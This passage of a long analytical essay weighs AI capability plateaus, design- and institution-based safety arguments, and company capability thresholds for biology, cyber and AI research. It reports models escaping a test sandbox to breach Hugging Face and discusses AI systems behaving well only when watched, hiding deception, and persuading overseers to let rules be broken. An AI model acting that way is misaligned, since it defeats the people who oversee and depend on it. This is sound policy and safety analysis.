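*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) fits a sigmoid to METR's time horizons for fifteen leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first, is steepest at its inflection point and then levels off. By this fit, the inflection point was 6 June 2025, so growth had already begun to slow.

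A sigmoid of this kind reaches half its final height at its inflection point. GPT-5, which OpenAI released two months after that date, had a time horizon of about two hours and seventeen minutes, so the curve implied a ceiling of less than five hours.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a two-part model because they thought two technologies had driven progress. It multiplies the base model's ability by a factor for reasoning, and each follows its own sigmoid. They proved that a product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points keeps growing until the last of those points and then levels off. When they fitted the model to METR's data, the inflection point came in November 2024 for the base model and June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened.

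The single sigmoid fitted the past much better than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 compared with 340. But Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was unfair. They chose their curve to minimise errors in the horizon itself, which gives the last few models most of the influence, while METR minimised errors in the horizon's logarithm. They also tested their curves on the same data they used to fit them. They presented the plateau as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, and said data alone could not rule out either.

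Later models soon passed the ceiling of the single curve. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in the same month as the paper, had a horizon of about twelve hours. The uncertainty was large, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even the lowest figure was above the ceiling. In January, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra had predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, and gave a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. She wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that by March her forecasts already felt much too conservative.

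METR's tasks then became too easy to measure the best models precisely. METR regards figures above sixteen hours as unreliable, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model in that range, according to The Decoder. The problem was partly a shortage of human data. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others.

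In November, METR published results from longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). So the flattening that the two-part model predicted for the summer had not appeared either. That model allows for new breakthroughs that restart growth, but unless its defenders can say in advance what counts as a breakthrough, almost any result would be compatible with it.

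In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI looked for a change of pace on four measures: the logarithm of METR's time horizon, Epoch's own index of many tests, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that allows a model five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch fitted eight types of curve to the earlier data and compared how well each predicted later results, mainly those of the next six months.

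Progress had sped up on three of the measures but not on WeirdML. On those three, the best description was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. None of the eight curves the study tried was a sigmoid, so it did not directly test whether a plateau was coming. The study also attributes the recent surge to reasoning, as Ge and colleagues do. Ge and colleagues differ from most people who expect continued growth mainly over whether something else will drive progress once the gains from reasoning run out.

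Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied to the sigmoid argument in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026). He accepts that every exponential eventually flattens, but says this doesn't help unless one can say when. Forecasters repeatedly expected the growth of solar power to level off, for instance, but it continued. He asks sceptics either to explain what will stop AI progress or to admit ignorance and use Lindy's law, under which a trend will on average last about as long again as it already has.

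Under one version of this rule, a trend that has lasted n years has a chance of t / (n + t) of ending within the next t years. If AI's rapid progress began in 2019, the chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%. This is a useful reply to anyone who is sure that the trend is about to end, but the same rule gives a 50% chance that it ends within seven years. Alexander's examples are also cases where people predicted a slowdown too early. In other cases, growth slowed sooner than predicted. Thorstad mentions a 1960 model in which world population would become infinite in 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

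A forecast of a slowdown is more persuasive if it comes with a mechanism. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January 2026 update, predicted that time horizons would grow more slowly in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. A company can raise that share from 1% to 10%, but it can't raise it tenfold again. The analysis put recent growth at about tenfold a year, equivalent to doubling every 3.6 months, so the horizon showed no such slowdown by November.

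Evidence from outside these tests is less favourable to rapid growth. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares forecasts with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For 1 September, an extrapolation from benchmarks gave a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about twelve minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes). OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

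Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI in its November tests, its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer, because reinforcement learning works best there. If progress stops below a dangerous level, it is more likely to do so in work that needs judgment than in programming or mathematics.

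### Would a plateau come low enough?

Human brains exist, so the laws of physics do not seem to limit AI to less than human ability. The claim that computers cannot do what brains do, or cannot do it at an affordable cost, is about biology or engineering and needs its own evidence. Whether progress could stop below a dangerous level therefore depends largely on whether roughly human ability would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

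Cappelen and colleagues argue that AI could be dangerous even if no single system were cleverer than a capable person, because there could be so many systems. They call this route to danger "supernumerosity". Once a company has trained a model, it can run many copies. A million copies working day and night at five times human speed would do the work of about 21 million people on a forty-hour week, and a conflict with them could be disastrous.

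Running many copies of a model can't fully make up for the model's limits. Copies tend to share the same blind spots, so if one can't judge whether a plan is sensible, a million may not be able to either. They would also need chips, electricity and access to important systems. Still, because AI can be copied, stopping just short of superintelligence would not be enough to keep it below a dangerous level. Progress would have to stop before AI could do most of what an able person does.

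A plateau would also have to apply to every method of building AI. For example, large language models might never learn to plan well in unfamiliar situations, and Cappelen and colleagues mention critics who say that such planning will require a new kind of architecture. In that case, the limits of language models would only delay dangerous AI, because researchers could invent something else.

Aircraft speeds rose through three or four generations of engine, according to Alexander. Each generation improved, reached a limit and gave way to a better one, so a forecast based on propellers would have been far too low. But the speed record eventually stopped at about 3,500 kilometres per hour, because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. AI progress could stop in the same way if going further became too expensive for what it offered. At present, companies have strong reasons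 to continue, and AI may already be speeding up the research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's November estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and METR's guess that AI accounted for most of the increase.

No known law requires AI to become dangerous, or requires progress to stop before it does, so a plateau below a dangerous level is possible but not necessarily likely. Recent measurements make it hard to argue that reasoning has a low ceiling, at least in mathematics and programming, where Epoch AI found that progress had sped up. Epoch also points out that AI companies deliberately targeted these fields, so the speed-up may not be general.

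The case for a plateau is therefore strongest for dangers that depend on judgment in messy situations, such as a long campaign to take power from people who are resisting. It is much weaker for dangers that depend mainly on technical skill, such as attacks on computer systems, where models can practise against a clear test of success.

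## The case that danger depends on goals, design and surroundings

A plateau in AI capability would protect people only by keeping AI weak. Some writers expect AI to become very capable but argue that no level of capability has to be dangerous. In their view, capability does harm only when combined with something else, such as a design that makes the system pursue open-ended goals, goals that conflict with people's own, or surroundings that give the system control over things that matter. People can change any of these without making the system less capable.

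### Many services instead of one agent

Most early writing on superintelligence described a single agent that improves itself and pursues goals in the world. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) offers another model, comprehensive AI services (CAIS). A service is a system that does a particular job, such as translating a document or looking for faults in an engineer's design. The Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* describes a service as delivering bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. Some services do AI research, so the collection keeps improving, and others build new services when a customer needs one. Drexler argues that such a collection could eventually do everything people want from a general agent, at a superhuman level.

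Drexler's main example is translation. A perfect translator would need to know a great deal about psychology, history and chemistry, perhaps more than any person does. But its task is to turn one text into another, and the task ends when the translation is finished. Effort spent on surviving or gathering resources would be wasted, and training that rewards both quality and efficiency would tend to remove it. The argument for instrumental convergence applies to goals that extend indefinitely into the future. Drexler points out that if almost any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence, as Bostrom holds, then a very high level of intelligence can be combined with a small, short task.

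A short task does not by itself keep a system from seeking more resources, though. Suppose a job takes ten seconds on one computer, and a second computer would double the speed. If getting the second computer takes an hour, the system has no reason to try. But a more capable system that could get it in one second would have a reason, because the whole job would then take six seconds. Drexler recalls a similar remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, that turning every available resource into chess-playing machinery could serve the narrow goal of playing the best possible game of chess. The limit on resources therefore matters as much as the limit on time, and somebody has to enforce it.

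Drexler thinks ordinary engineering provides ways to reduce the danger from advanced AI. Developers can test a finished service before release, restrict the information it receives and clear its memory between jobs. They can also have several different systems propose answers and others criticise those answers. Systems might conspire to deceive people, but this gets harder as their number and variety grow. If a deception needs ten independent critics to stay silent, and each has an even chance of exposing it, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. If the critics are ten copies of one model, they may all act alike, and the deception could succeed close to half the time.

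Drexler concedes that the same services could help someone build a dangerous agent or help criminals directly, and that agent-like behaviour might emerge from the way services interact. He writes that there is "no bright line between safe CAI services and unsafe AGI agents".

### A predictor without goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, largely accept the argument that AI agents are dangerous by default, and expect the risk to grow with capability and compute. They propose instead a Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories that account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If asked about a new drug, it would estimate the chance that the drug is safe and give its reasons, without having any goal for what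 people do next.

Scientist AI is supposed to become safer as it becomes more capable. An agent trained to earn rewards may use extra computing power to find loopholes in how its developers defined the reward. Scientist AI would instead be trained to give the correct probability of each answer, given the question and the data, and this training problem has a single best solution. More computing power would bring the system closer to that solution, leaving less room for hidden aims. However, the guarantee holds only as computing power grows without limit, and any real system would be an approximation.

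Even a system that only makes predictions can affect events. If it predicts that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure, while a prediction that the bank is sound may keep it sound. Either prediction could prove accurate, so a system that aims only at accuracy could in effect determine whether the bank fails. Bengio and colleagues would avoid this by asking the system what would happen if it did not exist or its answer had no effect.

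Another proposed use of Scientist AI is as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acts, the guardrail would estimate the probability that the action causes serious harm, and block the action if that probability is too high. The limit would have to be very strict because small risks accumulate over many actions. If an agent took a thousand actions a day, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm, the chance of serious harm at least once in a year would be about 31%.

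The main weakness of the design is that a simple loop can turn a predictor into an agent. A user asks which action is most likely to achieve some goal, carries it out, reports what happened and asks again. A short program could do the same without a person. The predictor is unchanged, but the combination pursues a goal, and a better predictor makes it more effective. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and say that technical guardrails, security around the system and law would have to prevent it. Their reply is reasonable, but it means the design protects much better against accidental loss of control than against people who want to build an agent.

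### The pressure to build agents

Many people want agents, and companies already sell ones that browse the web, send email and spend money for their users. Bengio and colleagues argue that competition between companies and between countries favours systems that are more autonomous, and so more dangerous. They cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about 10 quadrillion dollars, far more than anyone has invested in it.

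In an invented example of this pressure, two companies each choose between an AI system whose actions a person approves and one that acts alone, which is faster and cheaper. If both keep the person, each earns 10. If only one drops the person, it earns 14 and its rival earns 4. If both drop the person, accidents and lower prices leave each with 8. Each company earns more by dropping the person whatever the other does, but when both do so, each earns less than if both had kept the safer system.

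Drexler replies first that customers pay for results, which a general ability to develop services would supply without an agent that has open-ended goals of its own. A system that books a holiday acts in the world, but its job can still have a budget and an end. His second reply is that people have less reason to give up control of strategy than of tactics. In markets and battles, quick reactions matter, and people may well let AI control tactics. In strategy, the stakes are higher, speed matters less and people have time to judge the AI's advice.

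The first reply fits many of today's products, since a user usually sets the task. It gets weaker as people give agents longer tasks and standing instructions, such as running a business at a profit, because these have no natural end. Drexler himself expects that someone will build artificial general intelligence unless others prevent it. He hopes that advanced services will exist first and help contain it.

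Regulation can also change the incentives. Suppose each company in the example had to pay 5 for the risk it created by dropping the person. A company that did so would earn 9 instead of 14 if its rival kept the person, and 3 instead of 8 if its rival did not. Keeping the person would then earn more in either case. This kind of remedy worked in aviation, mining and meatpacking, according to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

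But a fine works only if there is an authority to impose it and a company left to pay it. A catastrophe might leave neither, and no government can fine a rival state. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that accidents mostly harm the country that allows them, so countries have little reason to race towards unsafe uses. They compare AI to nuclear power, which never set off an arms race as nuclear weapons did. But their analysis leaves out military AI, where the pressure between countries is probably strongest.

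### Suitable goals

An AI agent might still be safe because of what it wants. Under the earlier takeover formula, an agent that values human control above a successful takeover has no reason to attempt one, however capable it becomes. Its values would not need to be perfect, but it would need to care enough about leaving people in charge, and to keep caring when it had a real chance to take over.

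This is difficult. Developers must describe the goal well enough that the system can't satisfy the wording while defeating the purpose, which Bengio and colleagues compare to writing a law without loopholes. Training must then produce that goal, and the goal must survive later training and new situations. The owner's aims must also be harmless.

One good argument that training can supply such goals is that human writing contains an enormous amount of information about what people approve of. Drexler lists news, history, law, fiction and advice columns, and suggests that AI could learn from them to predict whether people would object to a plan. Developers would not have to write down all of ethics, because the system could learn people's objections much as it learns grammar. He also expects this ability to be developed before advanced agents, in time to help control them.

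Another argument is that nobody would give an important job to a system that had failed at smaller ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine telling a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. On this account, the ordinary process of adopting technology selects for systems that understand what people mean.

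Both arguments are reasons to expect fewer crude failures. The harder case is a system that knows what people want and behaves well because it is being watched. If a system passes a thousand varied tests, its developers can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 0.3% of the time in situations like those tests. They learn much less about situations the tests didn't include, such as a real opportunity to escape human control. Having a model of what people approve of doesn't solve this either, because the system could use it to work out what to hide.

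Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a system's internal workings, which a system can't do to its overseers, and they can use other AI systems to look for deceit. These methods may well be enough for some systems. But safety then depends on how fast detection improves compared with the ability to deceive, and nothing guarantees that detection will stay ahead. Suitable goals would make a very capable agent safe, but proving that an agent has such goals may be harder than instilling them.

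### Capability and power

The third version of the view relies less on what goes on inside an AI system. Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and distinguish it from capability. A brilliant strategist in a locked room is very capable but has little power. People usually worry that growing capability will give AI systems power, and that this power will lead to humans losing control. Those who expect superintelligence often doubt that anyone can keep capability from leading to power, so they try to give powerful systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep growing, but think people can stop it from turning into dangerous power.

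Institutions can do this in many ways without having a person approve every action. Narayanan and Kapoor think such approval would either become a formality or make institutions lose out to less safe competitors. An organisation can give a system access only to what its task requires, which computer security calls least privilege. It can also make actions reversible, monitor for unusual behaviour and install circuit breakers that stop everything when some limit is passed. A bank could let an AI prepare payments of any size but send only small ones. A more capable AI would prepare payments better but would still lack permission to send the large ones.

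Defences against misuse work on the same principle. A request for a persuasive email often doesn't reveal whether the email is for advertising or fraud, so training a model to refuse harmful requests will always be unreliable. Email filters, secure browsers and trained staff can stop the fraud whether a person or an AI wrote the message. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on screening purchases of dangerous materials. AI can strengthen many of these defences, for instance by finding weaknesses in software before attackers do.

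They also expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are costly. One widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. This was partly because its predictions drew on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, by which point a warning was no help to the doctor. Electricity did not clearly show up in productivity statistics until almost forty years after the first central power station, because factories had to be redesigned around it. Delays like these give institutions time to find problems and adjust.

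One objection is that institutions may hand over power to AI voluntarily. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect very fast progress, argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted. Hospitals were slow to buy sepsis software, but one study found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, often without the hospital having chosen to adopt it. The forecasters are most concerned about AI companies, governments and armed forces, which could matter more than thousands of cautious firms.

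Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, reply that having access to AI and using it occasionally differ from handing it control. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. They add that malpractice law and professional rules still apply to doctors who do. The two figures measure different things, but both suggest that doctors mostly use AI as an adviser. However, average use is a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe, which might need only one army or company to give an AI too much control.

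AI companies are an especially difficult case because they can use a new model in their own research as soon as it works. The AI Futures Project expects this to produce systems that can defeat ordinary controls, much as a determined intelligence service can get past a good password that stops most criminals. It accepts that controls are valuable while AI is close to human level. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that self-improvement cannot remove limits that lie outside the system, such as laws, permissions and the time that experiments take. They concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one.

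This disagreement depends partly on how far AI can outperform people who use AI tools. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained teams at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasters see no reason for the limit to be near present human performance, which has already improved with better methods. If the forecasters are right, an AI might persuade the people who enforce the rules to let it break them, so requiring human approval would offer less protection than it seems to.

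Slow adoption offers even less protection against misuse, because a criminal doesn't have to retrain staff or satisfy a regulator. Kapoor and Narayanan say so in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). With misuse, the outcome depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. They oppose broad restrictions on releasing models, partly because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best private ones. They would rather use those months to protect hospitals, schools, power grids and other weak targets, but they admit that governments have been slow to fund this.

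### A dangerous level that people can move

If these writers are right, the level of capability at which AI becomes dangerous depends on its goals, design and surroundings, much as the speed at which a car becomes dangerous depends on the road, the brakes and the driver. A system limited to translating text might not become dangerous at any level, while an agent built from the same model with access to a bank's computers might become dangerous at a fairly low one.

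Danger could still be the default, because somebody has to provide the limits on resources, careful training and better defences. Narayanan and Kapoor think existing institutions will provide most of these in the normal course of business, with investment and regulation where those institutions fall short. Bengio and his co-authors think the normal course of business leads to dangerous agents. The two groups largely agree about what could make AI safe, but disagree about what people will do unless something changes.

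The dangerous level can also change while capability is rising. Suppose AI has a capability of 4 on some scale and gains one point a year, and the dangerous level under present conditions is 8. If better defences raise the level by one point a year, AI never reaches it. If they raise it by half a point a year, AI reaches it in eight years. If people lower it by half a point a year by giving more capable systems more money, permissions and independence, AI reaches it in less than three years.

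The last case is a serious possibility because more capable systems are more useful, which gives people more reason to trust them with important work. Many people also make this choice separately. Even if a thousand companies keep their systems within narrow limits, one other company could give an equally capable system open-ended goals and wide access, and the overall danger would then depend on the capability level at which that system becomes dangerous.

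## The case for many thresholds, one for each kind of harm

Some writers reject the idea of a single dangerous level, even one that shifts with an AI's goals and surroundings, because a system can be a great help with one kind of harm and useless for another. They think we should ask what a system can do, for whom, and against what defences, rather than how intelligent it is.

### The trouble with a single scale

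AI need not become dangerous when it reaches human-level intelligence, though people often treat that as the threshold. A system that is worse than people at most things could still know enough about viruses to help someone make one. A system can also surpass people at something without being dangerous, as a computer did when it beat the world chess champion in 1997.

An IQ score for AI would not help much either. IQ is informative about people because someone who does well on one kind of mental test tends to do well on others, but that doesn't tell us whether AI abilities also rise together. Even if they do, the score would describe only the attacker. Kaj Sotala, who has written about how AI could cause a catastrophe, points out that the ability needed for serious harm depends on how well the world can defend itself. For example, a program that can break into a hospital's old computers might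 fail against a bank's.

Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, counts a capability as dangerous if it "materially weakens a constraint" on a realistic route to harm. Musheno reserves "significantly dangerous" for capabilities that let new people cause the harm, or make the harm much faster, larger, more reliable or easier to hide.

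Musheno pictures each harm as a gate that an actor reaches by ladder. The rungs are the things the actor needs, such as expertise, money, equipment and access, and AI can supply some of them. A state laboratory already has most of them, so a model that supplies two more might enable it to cause the harm while leaving a novice far short. The effect of a model depends on the harm as much as on the actor. A model can explain how to enrich uranium, but it can't supply centrifuges. It can write propaganda in any quantity, but the actor still needs an audience that trusts it.

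Hacking has few such obstacles, because the whole operation happens on computers. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on their hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. They climbed most of that ladder without a person's help, which no model has done for a nuclear weapon.

### A novice and a biological weapon

In the most studied path to catastrophe, a person with little training uses AI to make a biological weapon. That person needs at least four things: knowledge of what to do, the practical skill to do it, the materials and equipment, and the motivation to start and to continue through months of failure.

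Because the person needs all of these, help with one has a limited effect. Nobody knows the real chances, but suppose for illustration that a determined novice has a 10% chance of getting the knowledge, a 5% chance of acquiring the skill and a 10% chance of obtaining the materials, and that these chances are independent. The novice's chance of success is then one in 2,000. An AI that raises the chance of getting the knowledge to 50% raises the chance of success fivefold, to one in 400. Even an AI that guarantees the knowledge raises it only to one in 200 if the other two chances stay the same.

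Researchers measure such effects in uplift studies. Uplift is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task beyond what other tools allow. In a typical study, researchers give one group an AI model and another group only the internet, then compare how well the groups do on a safe task that resembles part of the dangerous one.

AI clearly makes lack of knowledge less of an obstacle. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for laboratory work with a virus, compared with those who had only the internet. Their probability of success rose by a smaller factor, which depends on the success rate with the internet alone. If that rate was 20%, 4.7 times the odds would raise it to 54%, and if it was only 2%, to about 9%.

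The evidence on skill is weaker. Models have outperformed experts on some written tests of troubleshooting, which suggests that they could help a novice whose experiment has gone wrong. However, a trial that put 153 people in a real laboratory found that AI had no significant effect on whether they completed a task with several stages. This is reassuring, but a trial of that size could miss an important effect. If 5% of people could finish without AI, and AI doubled that figure, then an even split of participants would give about four finishers in one group and eight in the other, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The trial also used models from the middle of 2025, which are now well out of date.

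AI does not supply materials, and how hard they are to get depends mostly on other people. Companies that make DNA to order can check who is buying and what the sequence is for. CSIS notes that the US government has a framework for this screening, but that an update due in August 2025 was still unfinished a year later.

Intent is harder to study. A model can affect it without persuading anyone to become a terrorist. Some people who would once have given up may try because success looks more likely, and the model's patient advice may keep them going.

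AI has loosened one constraint on this path a good deal, a second by an unknown amount, and the others only indirectly. A trained team faces different constraints. In 2026, researchers used AI to design thousands of genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They built and tested nearly 300 of them, and 16 worked. The work required experts, specially adapted models and a good laboratory, so the result is weak evidence of what novices could do, but it would matter to a team that already had these things.

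### From tripwires to company rules

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, explains how to turn this way of thinking into a rule. A company promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain ability, which he calls a tripwire, and to delay the model if the safeguards are not ready.

A good tripwire is an ability that could plausibly lead to harm and could arrive fairly soon. The safeguards against it must be difficult enough to need preparation, since a company can adopt easy ones at once. The damage must also be very large, which Karnofsky takes to mean a real possibility of more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion, counting only the damage that would remain after people had reacted. AI that is good at fraud might fail this last condition, because banks would improve their defences after the first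 incidents.

He proposes six tripwires. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one covering help to non-experts and the other help to a state programme. Two more concern hacking. The last two are the ability to make professional persuasion far more cost-effective and to automate or greatly speed up AI research.

Karnofsky pairs the tripwires with what he calls limit evals, the hardest tests that anyone could practically run. For biology, the test might be whether an AI can guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon. A model that can't answer questions about biology can't guide an amateur either, so easier tests are informative until models pass them.

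AI companies call their versions capability thresholds. The table summarises Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (the version that took effect in July 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025).

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Known weapons: significant help to people with a basic technical background. Novel weapons: replaces the rare experts a well-funded team would need. | High: meaningful help to novices with known threats. Critical: lets experts develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the work itself. | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm. |
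| Cyber | No separate threshold. | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems unaided. | Help with high-impact attacks that adds severe expected harm. |
| AI research | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or doubles the pace of progress. | High: like giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer. Critical: fully automated AI research. | AI progress well above historical rates, or full automation of any AI research team at Google. |

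OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model rated High, and during development as well for one rated Critical. The company began rewriting its safety framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

Any threshold for uplift needs a baseline, and comparing each model only with the previous one can hide a large increase in risk. Suppose each new model makes an attack 20% more likely to succeed than the last one did. No model looks alarming compared with its predecessor, but after five releases the attack is about two and a half times as likely to succeed. Anthropic avoids this problem for novel weapons by comparing a model with a world that has only the best AI of 2023.

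Anthropic also has a threshold for misaligned systems that depends partly on how the systems are used. It applies when people rely heavily on AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for independent action and deception. A company could therefore cross it just by giving an existing model more access.

Crossing a threshold at Anthropic no longer has the consequences it once had. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that if one careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally.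 The argument is reasonable, but the safeguards a threshold triggers may now fall short of what the company itself thinks the danger requires.

### Thresholds that companies have crossed

Companies have rarely been able to say exactly when a model crossed a biological threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

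The uncertainty did not go away as models improved. In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having crossed the threshold for known weapons. But the company found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use the model to make them, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, though it called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusions about both thresholds for Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty about novel weapons.

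For novel weapons, the evidence comes mostly from exercises in which people attempt difficult scientific work with a model's help. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that the September decision relied mainly on the model's failure to supply strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. In November, Anthropic ran a similar exercise with Mythos 5.2 (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Teams had 16 hours for a problem involving either bacteriophages or rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no report has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

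The model therefore saved a great deal of time and labour, but it did not greatly reduce the need for good judgement, and its plans were not likely to work. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold, but he asks what result would have counted as crossing it, and he doubts that this method would catch a sudden change in advance. gentic.news similarly argues that a company that waits for evidence of danger will tend to conclude that a threshold has not been crossed, because such evidence is hard to collect. Intermediate warning levels could make companies act sooner.

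OpenAI has been more confident about hacking than anyone has been about biology, probably because a test of hacking can involve real software and a clear result. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that preliminary evidence suggested its Astra model might meet the Critical threshold. The company strengthened its monitoring and security before it was sure. After further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra did meet the threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

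The threshold for AI research has caused the most disagreement. Anthropic considers it crossed if the company observes or expects the pace of progress to double, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling the pace means making two years' normal progress in one. If a normal year brought a ninefold improvement, a year at the doubled pace would bring an 81-fold one.

In August, Anthropic reported a speed-up of less than double. METR disputed how the company presented this in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR had seen the private version of the report and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from its figures. It thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking it had not. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up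 the Teams Building AI* that METR later made its own estimate of about two, which ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method and fell to 1.4 when the analysis included other companies' models. Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the investigation, concluded from the same evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

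On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amendment to its prospectus that it had met the threshold. Unusually, it based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the technical report on Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, describes that model as not having met the threshold. Both statements can be true, since the report concerns a single model and the amendment concerns the company's overall pace. Zinner also explains that expectations might be the right basis because the research behind faster progress is already over by the time test scores reveal it. Anthropic admitted that it had failed to notice an earlier acceleration until afterwards. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and Anthropic had METR remove most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

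This threshold differs from the others because faster AI research is not itself a harm. Anthropic includes it because such research could bring all the other dangerous abilities very quickly. If that happened, a model might cross many thresholds at nearly the same time, and the idea of a single dangerous level would be roughly right.

None of these crossings has led to a catastrophe. Companies set thresholds to trigger safeguards in good time, so a threshold should be below the level where catastrophe becomes likely. The safeguards may also be working. Anthropic offers the same underlying model in two versions: Fable, which is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse, and Mythos, which has fewer safeguards and is only for approved organisations. The boundary between allowed and blocked requests can move without any change in the model. Constantin (2026), *Anthropic loosens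 Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, while still barring work in fields such as virology. Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that whether someone can misuse an AI to build a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and tests. This is true while the developer controls the model, but safeguards on a company's own service don't protect anyone if a thief copies the weights.

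### Limits on risk

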